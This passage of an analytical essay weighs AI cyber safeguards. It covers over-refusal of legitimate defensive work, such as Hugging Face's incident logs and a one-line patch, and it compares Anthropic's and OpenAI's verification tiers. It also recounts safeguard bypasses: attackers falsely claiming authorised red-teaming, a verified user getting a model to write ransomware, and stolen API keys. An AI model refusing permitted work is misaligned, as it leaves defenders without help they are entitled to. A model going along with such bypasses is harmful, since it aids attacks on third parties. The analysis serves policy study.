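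The existing evidence lacks a test that runs the same defensive tasks on every major model before and after each change to its safeguards. Anthropic has published a list of tasks that such a test could start from. Its benign category includes fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs, responding to incidents and reverse engineering malware (taking malicious software apart to see how it works). Anthropic says any blocks on these tasks are likely to be false positives. The list's dual-use categories include harder cases, such as scanning public systems or developing an exploit for an authorised test.

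Experts from outside the AI companies should write the tasks, rate them on Irregular's scales and record which ones they disagree about. They should also include some ordinary programming tasks, to show whether a change affected security work in particular, and some clearly harmful requests, to show whether a drop in refusals came from a better classifier or a greater tolerance for risk. They should keep part of the set secret so that providers can't tune their safeguards to it.

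In each run, testers should use an ordinary account with no exemption and repeat every task several times. They should record whether the model refused, a classifier blocked the request, or a weaker model answered. Answers from a weaker model are easy to miss because Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log, not in the answer. For vague answers, testers should check whether the work got done, such as whether a patch closed the flaw, instead of searching for apologies.

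Testers won't know when a provider will change its safeguards, so they would have to run the set on launch day and at least weekly afterwards. Even a weekly schedule could have missed the first version of Fable 5, which was available for less than four days. A tester who sends exploit requests every week may also trigger extra checks on the whole account, in which case the results would show tightening that other users never saw. To avoid this, testers would need fresh accounts or a provider's promise to exempt theirs from those checks.

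The size of the set depends on how small a change it has to detect. About 200 tasks are enough to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 20%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% takes roughly 1,800, though running the same tasks each time reduces that somewhat.

To judge whether an incident caused a lasting change, the testers would compare the provider that had the incident with one that didn't. These figures are invented.

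| Provider | Before the incident | Just after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the incident | 10% | 25% | 16% |
| Similar rival, no incident | 10% | 12% | 13% |

The first provider loosened its limits between the second and third measurements, which rules out a strong ratchet. It still ended up 6 points stricter than it began, while the rival became 3 points stricter. The 3-point difference could be a weak ratchet if the reason for the tightening had lapsed by the third measurement. The comparison could miss part of the effect if the incident also frightened the rival, as Moussouris believed the June order frightened every American developer.

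Anthropic came closest to such a test when it compared Fable 5.1's safeguards with older ones on its users' defensive sessions. But Anthropic chose the sessions itself, and because they were all defensive, they left out penetration testing.

The exercise suggests that Anthropic can still run old safeguards on new tasks. If it has kept both the June 9 and July 1 versions of Fable's classifiers, it could run the same tasks through both and measure how the order changed refusals of legitimate security work. Outsiders can't do this because they have access only to the current version.

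## Which defenders bear the cost, and who can get an exemption?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's responders wanted AI to help them read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and they first tried leading commercial models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this work required submitting real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers that directed the attack, and the providers' safeguards blocked those requests.

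The responders switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours, and the company says it usually takes days.

Fortune (2026) reports that the refusals came from Anthropic's Opus and Fable. It quotes a later Hugging Face report saying that the models "refused a large part of that work", though they presumably did the rest. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the models treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. Falling back from Fable to Opus helps little when Opus refuses too. Anthropic classes incident response and reverse engineering malware as benign, so by its own standard many of these refusals were probably mistakes.

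### What Hugging Face lost and gained

The refusals slowed Hugging Face's investigation after the break-in, though its disclosure doesn't give the length of the delay. They don't seem to have made the break-in itself worse. According to noze, the intruder went unchecked because Hugging Face's systems hadn't ranked the alerts as urgent enough, so nobody saw the whole attack while it was under way. The refusals would have done much more harm if the company had had no other model to use, because reading 17,600 actions by hand was not practical.

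The switch also let Hugging Face keep the credentials in the log, some of which may still have worked, on its own machines and away from any outside company. Because Anthropic retains data, a careful security team might have preferred to work in-house even if no safeguard had intervened, so we shouldn't attribute the whole cost of running a private model to the refusals.

Few companies could have copied Hugging Face, whose business is running AI models. It used a quantised version of GLM 5.2, which needs less memory because it stores the model's numbers less precisely, but even that takes expensive hardware. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, says running a leading model in-house isn't realistic for most security teams. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a victim without a large server would be left helpless, and another replied that four small desktop AI machines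 would be enough.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, gives similar advice in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. She also complains that no leading provider offers incident responders a verified way around the refusals, which is slightly overstated because Anthropic and OpenAI both had verification schemes by then. But a scheme that takes days to approve an applicant is little help to a company that applies after an attack has begun.

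*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Others concluded that defenders need tools no provider can switch off. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that promise to share open security tools. Platformer says frustration over the Hugging Face refusals led to the alliance.

### Needing permission to fix one's own product

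Ordinary developers run into the same safeguards on much smaller jobs. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product they were building. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it from finishing. This was in November, after Anthropic had loosened Fable's limits twice, though the post doesn't name the model the engineer used.

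Anthropic lets anyone patch a known issue, so this block looks like a false positive. An exemption is a poor remedy for that, because developers must prove who they are to do something the rules already allow, and most will reasonably decide not to apply just to make a one-line fix. techtipsy objected to waiting several business days, handing over a passport or other ID, and giving up any exemption from data retention. The last objection is only partly right, because Anthropic lets organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos keep it for internal security work, though a lone developer is unlikely to have one.

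The post's other complaint is harder to settle. When attackers start using a well-known exploit, techtipsy wants to know whether someone could adapt the published code to attack the product. The administrator in the first section had a similar question about a web server. Claude refused and offered an older model, which also resisted. Anthropic does consider that the user may need approval for this kind of question, but applying won't help someone who needs the answer today.

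At least one red-teamer, someone who simulates attacks to test a company's defences, had an easier time with the application itself. This was the developer whose question about git hooks set off a block. According to *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, approval for dual-use work came a few days after the application, in April 2026.

### Anthropic's three tiers

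Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one access level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include recent versions of the less restricted Mythos. When Anthropic first offered Mythos in April, only hand-picked partners could use it, many of them through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure critical software. Independent researchers can now apply for access.

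| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
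| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None given |

Some activities stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The administrator with the web server would probably need only the first tier, which covers "vulnerability triage and validation". But the best way to confirm a flaw is real is often to exploit it, and exploit development belongs to the second tier. Wherever Anthropic sets the boundary, people whose work is close to it won't know which tier they need until a request fails.

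Individuals prove their identity with an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations add their legal name, address and registration number, and must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Red-team applicants also need background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

Red-team applicants also have to show that they do this kind of work. Internal testers can cite the cybersecurity section of their company's annual report or a recognised security certificate, but must also give evidence of their skill, such as published research. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. Without either of these or one of two industry memberships that Anthropic accepts, it needs at least two testers with offensive security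 certifications, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or similar document.

Members without a retention exemption must let Anthropic keep their data. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store that data in cloud systems they control, but the option isn't generally available yet.

A tier covers only an organisation's own security work. To test for clients, a firm needs a further approval for each service, which takes about a week. Clients may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. Products that let customers type their own prompts to a model with looser safeguards don't yet qualify.

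### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's programme Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that the company divided it into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red on August 10. Blue is for defensive tasks such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and similar research, and only organisations can apply for it.

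The tiers also differ in which models they loosen safeguards on. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else, and only Red loosens them. On the original GPT-6 Astra, Blue users get looser safeguards only if their organisation also has Red approval. Red also gives access to the models trained for security work, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires an additional approval.

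An individual who wants defensive help from the best available model is therefore better off with Anthropic, which includes Mythos 5.2 in its lowest tier. OpenAI has said it is working on giving Blue users looser limits on Astra.

OpenAI asks individuals for a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Applicants must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and account recovery by email. Someone who loses a key but has saved a recovery code must wait 48 hours to get back in, and OpenAI warns that a person who loses every sign-in method and recovery code may lose the account permanently. In an earlier version of its instructions, OpenAI gave existing users until September 1 to comply, but it later extended the deadline to October 1.

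OpenAI doesn't say how long approval should take. Its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Even people who lost access in August because of OpenAI's own error had to reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI is less demanding than Anthropic about data retention, since joining Daybreak doesn't by itself change a customer's settings.

### Why the companies care about keys

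An account with loosened safeguards is worth stealing. A thief who copies a verified user's API key, the string of characters that lets software use a model, may get the looser limits without any identity check. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a break-in at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of its Console service's users.

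Anthropic currently requires members of its lowest tier to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, 2026, it won't accept static or long-lived keys from them. Their software will instead have to authenticate through a system that automatically issues short-lived credentials. Members will also need multi-factor authentication that a fake login page can't defeat.

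These are sensible rules, and a company with a security department may already follow most of them. But an open-source maintainer who runs one script on one server has to rebuild that setup to meet them. Security requirements like these take about the same amount of work whether ten people or ten thousand will use the result, so they burden the smallest applicants most.

### Five defenders compared

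| Defender | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's security team | Defense Access; Red Team Access for its own testers | Blue; Red after separate approval | Administration |
| Small testing firm | Red Team Access with proof; separate approval for client work | Red, if approved | Weeks of waiting, certificates, background checks |
| Independent bug hunter | Defense Access, with Mythos | Blue, with normal limits on the newest models | ID, security hardware, no offensive tier |
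| Developer on a free plan | No exemption | No exemption | Rephrasing, a weaker model or a subscription |
| Responder without approval, during an attack | Defense Access, target two days | Blue, no stated wait | Delay |

The bank has the most choice. A listed bank already publishes much of the evidence Anthropic wants, and it has staff to fill in the forms. OpenAI courted such companies early. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations that had joined by April, seven of them large banks. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most large organisations to begin with Blue and seek Red separately. The bank's troubles come later and are mostly administrative. Under Anthropic's rules, for instance, every administrator of a company's API account counts towards the limit of 75 red-team users. If the company exceeds that limit, all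 its workspaces lose access until it is back within it.

A small testing firm competes with the bank's internal testers but has to prove more to qualify. If it applied for one approval after the other and Anthropic met its target times for both, the firm would wait about three weeks before it could use the looser limits for a client. Anthropic says its red-team reviews are running late. A one-person firm with no accreditation, industry membership or credited discovery can't qualify, because the remaining route requires two certified testers. OpenAI's rules seem simpler for client work. They allow a firm to test systems with the owner's explicit authorisation, as long as the client never gets access to the model.

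Independent bug hunters look for flaws in companies' products, often for a reward and under rules the company has published, and their job includes demonstrating what they find. Both providers will give them looser limits for analysing a flaw, but neither accepts individuals into the tier that covers exploit development, however good their record. A researcher with a long list of discoveries may have a stronger claim to that tier than a newly registered company. The providers presumably prefer companies because a company has more to lose and can supervise its staff.

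The developer on the free plan can't apply to either programme. Most of that developer's work needs no exemption, so the loss is small if the classifiers work well. When they wrongly flag a request, a paying customer can apply for an exemption, while the free user can only rephrase the question, accept a weaker answer or go elsewhere. OpenAI has tried to help some people who can't afford access. It committed $10 million in credits to security projects, and in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* it invites non-profits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations to ask for subsidised access, but those categories don't cover a hobbyist whose app stores a few hundred people's addresses.

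Responders without approval may lose the most from a single refusal. Hugging Face analysed its log within hours, so even if it had applied to Anthropic's present programme at the first refusal, an approval within the two-day target could still have arrived after the work was done. A company applying must also confirm that its keys and logins are well protected, which may be hard to do honestly on the day an intruder has stolen them. Hiring an incident-response firm doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the firm needs its own approval for client work.

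A provider could narrow this gap without opening its programme to everyone by giving existing business customers a few hours of provisional access for reading attack logs, then reviewing the case afterwards. Impostors would claim emergencies, but an explanation of what an attacker has already done is usually less useful to a criminal than a new exploit. For now, a company that wants to use commercial models during an incident has to get approved beforehand, and companies with nobody in charge of security are the least likely to have done so.

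### Organisations outside the United States

Anthropic doesn't limit its first two tiers to Americans. It accepts British testing accreditations as evidence, so it evidently expects some foreign firms to qualify. But it reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. A European grid operator that wanted its most dangerous tests done under Specialized Access would therefore have to let the US government examine its plan. Anthropic says the first tier suits most operators, so most won't need to do this.

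OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region and that it can't approve accounts in the excluded ones. All 17 early members it named in April are American, although that list wasn't meant to be complete.

Foreign defenders can also be less sure that their access will last. SANS's *SEC536* notes that when the US government began to relax its June order, it reopened Mythos 5 first to certain US organisations. Foreign ones had to wait another four days. The delay was short, but a hospital in Spain or a bank in Singapore had no say in it, and being verified by Anthropic would not have helped. Foreign companies therefore have a stronger reason than American ones to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

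### The case for checking identities

Attackers do claim to have permission. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes a campaign in which the attacker repeatedly told Claude that the work was an authorised red-team exercise. Claude did most of the scanning, exploitation and password theft. OpenAI's Codex refused some direct requests but helped with other parts of the work. Such attacks would be even easier if models believed every claim of permission.

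Checking identities lets a provider relax its limits for a group that contains few criminals. Suppose that, of the 1,000,000 security requests sent to the hypothetical provider in the second section, verified users send 600,000 of the legitimate ones and only 600 of the malicious ones.

| Group | Extra malicious requests stopped by the stricter threshold | Extra legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked per malicious one stopped |
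|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 400 | 59,400 | about 149 |
| Verified users | 24 | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| Everyone else | 376 | 23,400 | about 62 |

A strict threshold for verified users would now be very wasteful, so the provider should give them the looser one. This is the best argument for trusted access programmes, and it holds even if a few criminals get through the checks.

But the last row shows that verification can leave unverified users worse off. If the provider thinks a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a blocked request, it would keep the looser threshold for everybody before introducing verification, because the stricter one is justified only above a ratio of 149. After verification, that ratio falls to 62 for unverified users, so the provider should be stricter with them. The ratio falls because the honest defenders who could prove their identity have left the group,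 and criminals make up a larger share of those who remain. Verification can therefore reduce the total burden on defenders while increasing it for free users, beginners and people who don't want to share their passport.

OpenAI's looser limits for verified users and tighter ones for everyone else fit this pattern, although rising capability could explain them too.

### Are these checks like a bank's?

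The red teamer's post about git hooks compares Anthropic's programme with the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. US laws made banks liable for what criminal customers did with their money, even if the banks chose not to look. Banks therefore verify each customer's identity, learn the customer's normal activity, and examine riskier customers more closely. Anthropic likewise checks IDs, uses classifiers to flag suspicious requests, and demands more evidence from people who do offensive security work.

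The comparison explains the paperwork well, but a bank can see more of what its customer is doing. It knows where a payment is going and often who owns the other account, whereas an AI company can't check every server a verified tester asks about. The identity check mainly provides someone to hold responsible, which should discourage verified users from misusing the model but does little against a stolen account.

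Banks also have a legal duty to run their checks, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI designed theirs themselves. The post raises the possibility that Anthropic is partly protecting itself against lawsuits over attacks carried out with its models. If courts or legislators made AI companies liable, the companies would have more reason to verify people carefully and to turn away anyone who is hard to verify. Banks have closed the accounts of some charities and money-transfer businesses because the risk of a penalty outweighed the small profit. Independent researchers could be turned away too, because they bring in little revenue and take as long to check as a paying company.

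Verification can also loosen safeguards too much. After joining Anthropic's programme in April, the post's author got Opus 4.7 to write ransomware, which the approval had excluded. The author was only demonstrating the gap, but a criminal with a convincing application could have done the same. Anthropic has since divided the programme into tiers with different limits. That should help, but a single test of an older model can't show whether it has.

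### Which costs have been measured?

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models refuse some legitimate defensive requests | Data, mostly from 2024 models |
| Safeguards blocked much of one real investigation | The victim's own account |
| A refusal made an attack more damaging | No documented case here |
| Independent researchers can get less than companies | The providers' published rules |
| Approval takes days or weeks | Company targets and one applicant's account |
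| Small firms fail verification more often | No figures |

Only the first of these claims rests on a large sample, the competition prompts that Campbell and colleagues studied, and their study didn't show that the refusals made anyone less secure. Its figures contradict the more sweeping complaints. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology reseller WWT, says blanket refusals end up "reliably obstructing defense", but the models in the study answered nearly nine in ten prompts. It would be more accurate to say that refusals obstruct defense unpredictably, which may be almost as bad for someone in the middle of an incident.

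The claim that access is unequal is the best-supported one about who bears the burden, because it follows from the rules and doesn't depend on anyone's recollection. The rules don't show how strictly reviewers apply them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programme pages give no numbers of applications, approvals or rejections, so a small firm can't find out its chances before it gathers the documents.

Cisco Talos recommends that organisations monitor how often models refuse their requests. A security team that logged each refusal, the task it interrupted and the time it took to finish another way would be able to estimate within a few months how much refusals slow its work. Providers could use their own records to publish approval rates and typical waits for each kind of exemption applicant.

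## Do the refusals slow attackers enough to justify the cost?

Critics of strict safeguards say that refusals hurt defenders but not attackers. Cisco Talos calls the work that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty" and says attackers can avoid it by picking a model that doesn't refuse. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security adds that attackers also have foreign models, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos.

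Refusals would hinder defenders without slowing attackers only if open-weight models were good enough for the attacks people want to carry out, attackers switched to them, and defenders could not. Each of these conditions is partly true. Refusals probably slow attackers on the hardest work, such as developing exploits. They seem to achieve much less on routine tasks, where they also hinder defenders most often.

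### Attackers still use closed models

Many spies and criminals use AI companies that keep records of their requests, which they would have little reason to do if open-weight models served them equally well. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company links to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. A state-backed group could surely have afforded to run an open-weight model privately, so it presumably thought Claude was worth the risk of exposure.

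Later cases look similar. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes Russian spies, data-theft gangs and a lone French-speaking hacktivist, all using Claude. Some of them used API keys stolen from other customers. This is weak evidence that attackers prefer closed models, because stolen keys also provide free computing power and make the activity look like the owner's. But one criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all unsuccessful, which suggests that the criminal expected it to be better than the free models.

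The underground market also depends partly on closed models. Google reports that Xanthorox, a criminal AI service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial ones.

None of this shows how common the practice is, because each company sees only its own users. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine appears in none of their reports. Even if nine in ten attackers had already switched to open-weight models, Anthropic could still have found many cases among the rest.

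Cisco Talos says that state-backed groups moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them, but it gives no example. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a better-documented case involving propaganda. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider operation ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines. The refusal seems to have prevented nothing, but the same may not be true of hacking, because a weaker model can write abusive posts far more easily than exploits.

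Some attackers combine models rather than switching from one to another. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that foreign groups typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plan. A refusal may therefore move one step of an operation to another model and leave the rest unchanged.

### How far behind are the open models?

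*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short security tasks. On simulated networks, where a model must sustain a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also found that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

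A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out in July. The table gives the main results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The exploit tasks used known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and the simulated company network had about 20 machines.

| Test | Best closed models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code (41 tasks) | 20 on average | 0 |
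| Average progress through a 32-step attack on the network | Step 28.5 | Step 17 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 for the top two | 1 |

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so these figures show what the models can do without them, not what an ordinary customer could get. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry more recently estimated that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. Barry used a different method from AISI, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has grown.

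Models improve a lot in half a year at the current pace. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack in the table, and by July a model that anyone could soon download had done it once. But the closed models had advanced further. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat AISI's hardest network, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat it. The difference in what downloadable and closed models can do can therefore grow even if the downloadable ones stay the same number of months behind.

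### What an attacker loses by switching

If 100 attackers each tried once to break into a network like the simulated one, about 65 would succeed with the best closed models and no safeguards. If refusals pushed all of them to Kimi K3, about 10 would succeed. Refusals would therefore prevent about 55 break-ins, so they aren't useless just because attackers can switch models.

The real gain would be smaller because attackers can try again. With a one-in-ten chance each time, ten independent attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. Retrying is also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with $85 for the older Claude models they roughly matched. But a company's security team might notice the failed attempts before one worked, whereas the simulated network had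 no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Retrying would probably help less with the exploits, since Kimi K3 didn't get full control in any of the 41 tasks.

Refusals prevent fewer break-ins as open models improve. If the open model's success rate rose from 10% to 55%, refusals would prevent only 10 of the 65 break-ins, while still blocking as many legitimate requests as before. At the second section's hypothetical ratio of 149 legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one stopped, the number of legitimate requests blocked per break-in prevented would rise from about 270 to about 1,500.

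As long as closed models keep advancing, the newest ones will have some abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere, and refusals remain useful for those. But each restriction loses much of its value once an open model can do the same thing. Any test of the ratchet claim needs a rough date for when the reason for a restriction lapses, and the point at which open models catch up provides one. If AISI's gap of four to seven months held, then between October 2026 and January 2027 open models would match what Fable 5 could do at its June launch. It may take longer, as AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in ability that began with Mythos Preview.

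AISI sees the gap as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Refusals help preserve that time by keeping the same abilities from attackers, but they waste some of it whenever they stop a defender from finding or fixing a flaw. This strengthens the case for approving verified defenders quickly, because a month's wait would use up a quarter of a four-month head start.

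### Can defenders switch too?

Some defenders can switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did when it moved to GLM 5.2 during its July investigation. Cisco Talos suggests renting space on a service that hosts such models, or having companies in the same industry pay for a shared one. Attackers also need hardware and skill, and a lone criminal can't run a very large model any more easily than a small security team can.

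Still, defenders have rules to follow. A hospital can't send patient data to whichever service is available, and its security staff usually need approval for a new tool. Cisco Talos says that buying the necessary chips can take months and that dedicated rented capacity is often scarce. Platformer reported in July that the US government was considering sanctions on Chinese models, which could also cut American companies off from the best open-weight ones, though criminals would presumably ignore the sanctions.

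So the burden is uneven, but less so than Cisco Talos suggests when it says most defenders don't have the option of switching.

### Logs, bans and reports to the police

Besides refusing requests, the provider of a closed service can use its records to find and stop attackers the model has already helped. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The incident also led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards by improving its cyber classifiers, though it doesn't say whether the change blocked more legitimate work.

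Nobody can monitor or ban the users of an open-weight model running on a private machine, or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these abilities once it releases the weights.

Detection often comes too late for the first victims. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 report used stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Banned users also sometimes return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back to ChatGPT after a ban.

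These other tools make it harder to say when a refusal is worthwhile. A refused attacker may move to an open model that nobody is monitoring, while one who gets help with a minor task stays where the provider can identify the wider operation and warn its victims. A provider might therefore protect people better by answering low-risk requests and watching for patterns than by refusing. Refusing would still be better for the most dangerous requests, because an attacker could use a working exploit before anyone reviewed the logs. Monitoring would also reduce defenders' privacy.

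### Where refusals do the most good

The case for refusing is strongest for exploit development. Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41, which suggests that attackers can't yet get an open model to do the hardest exploit work. Fewer people have a legitimate need for exploit development than for debugging, and those who do can often prove it.

Attackers' use of AI is a real danger. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who, Google believes, used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day). They planned to use it on many victims at once, and Google's early discovery may have prevented that. Google doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini, and doesn't identify another, so we can't tell whether a stricter closed model would have stopped them. Anthropic found a group in China using Claude to search for flaws around the clock.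 One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Most criminals don't need new flaws, though. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that old ones still bring in enough money, and reports no sign of an increase in zero-day use. Anthropic's 2026 report partly supports this, saying that AI adds more risk by speeding up the whole attack than by producing exploits. The attacks Anthropic saw relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Blocking exploit development should therefore hinder ambitious groups much more than ordinary thieves.

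Malware is a better target for refusals aimed at ordinary crime. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year. About 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, nearly always malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Few defenders need to write new malware, so refusing to write it does them little harm, but they do need to analyse malware that someone else wrote.

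Google says attackers use AI most often for research and troubleshooting, the same as everyone else. A provider could deny them that help only by denying it to everyone.

Refusals are hardest to justify inside the safety margin, where Anthropic blocks some of the routine fixing and testing that Moussouris defended in June. Attackers can usually get this kind of help elsewhere. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI gave it, though it refused most openly malicious questions. In Anthropic's own tests, an older Kimi model produced the same exploit demonstration that alarmed the government in June. A refusal delays an attacker by a few minutes, but it may leave a defender whose employer has approved only Claude with a weaker answer.

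Anthropic could reply that the margin is there to contain weak jailbreaks, not to stop these tasks. That is useful, but only while open models can't do the dangerous tasks beyond the margin. As open models catch up, the margin prevents less harm, and Anthropic should be able to narrow it.

The best evidence for strict safeguards is that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. Every hacking case in its report involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic says the safeguards on its strongest models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work, and those safeguards may well have deterred attackers. But Fable was open to the public for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic can't report misuse it didn't detect. The finding also doesn't show whether the safeguards' wide margin helped or whether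 blocking only the dangerous tasks would have been enough.

### The attacks that never happened

When a refusal prevents an attack, there is no victim to report it. The provider sees only a blocked request and can't tell whether the person gave up, went to another model or was a defender. Threat reports mostly describe attackers who got at least some help, so they may understate how well refusals work. They can also overstate it, because a provider may count an operation as disrupted when the attackers have moved elsewhere.

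OpenAI said in October 2025 that attackers were using its models to work faster and weren't gaining new offensive abilities. It had reported more than 40 networks by then, but that count included scams and propaganda as well as hacking. The statement also predates the large jump in model ability that AISI measured in April 2026, so it is weak evidence of what attackers would gain from today's models without safeguards.

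An experiment could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers could ask professional penetration testers to break into a practice network and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would get only an open-weight model, the second would also get a closed model with its public safeguards on, and the third would get the same two models with the closed model's safeguards off. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the safeguards slow attackers who can switch to an open-weight model. Repeating the experiment with people repairing the network would show how much the same safeguards slow defenders. AISI already has suitable networks, and CAISI has measured how far the public versions of models get with exploit tasks before they refuse or a safeguard blocks them. But the experiment couldn't measure how many real attackers would give up after the first refusal, because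 its participants would have agreed to attack the network.
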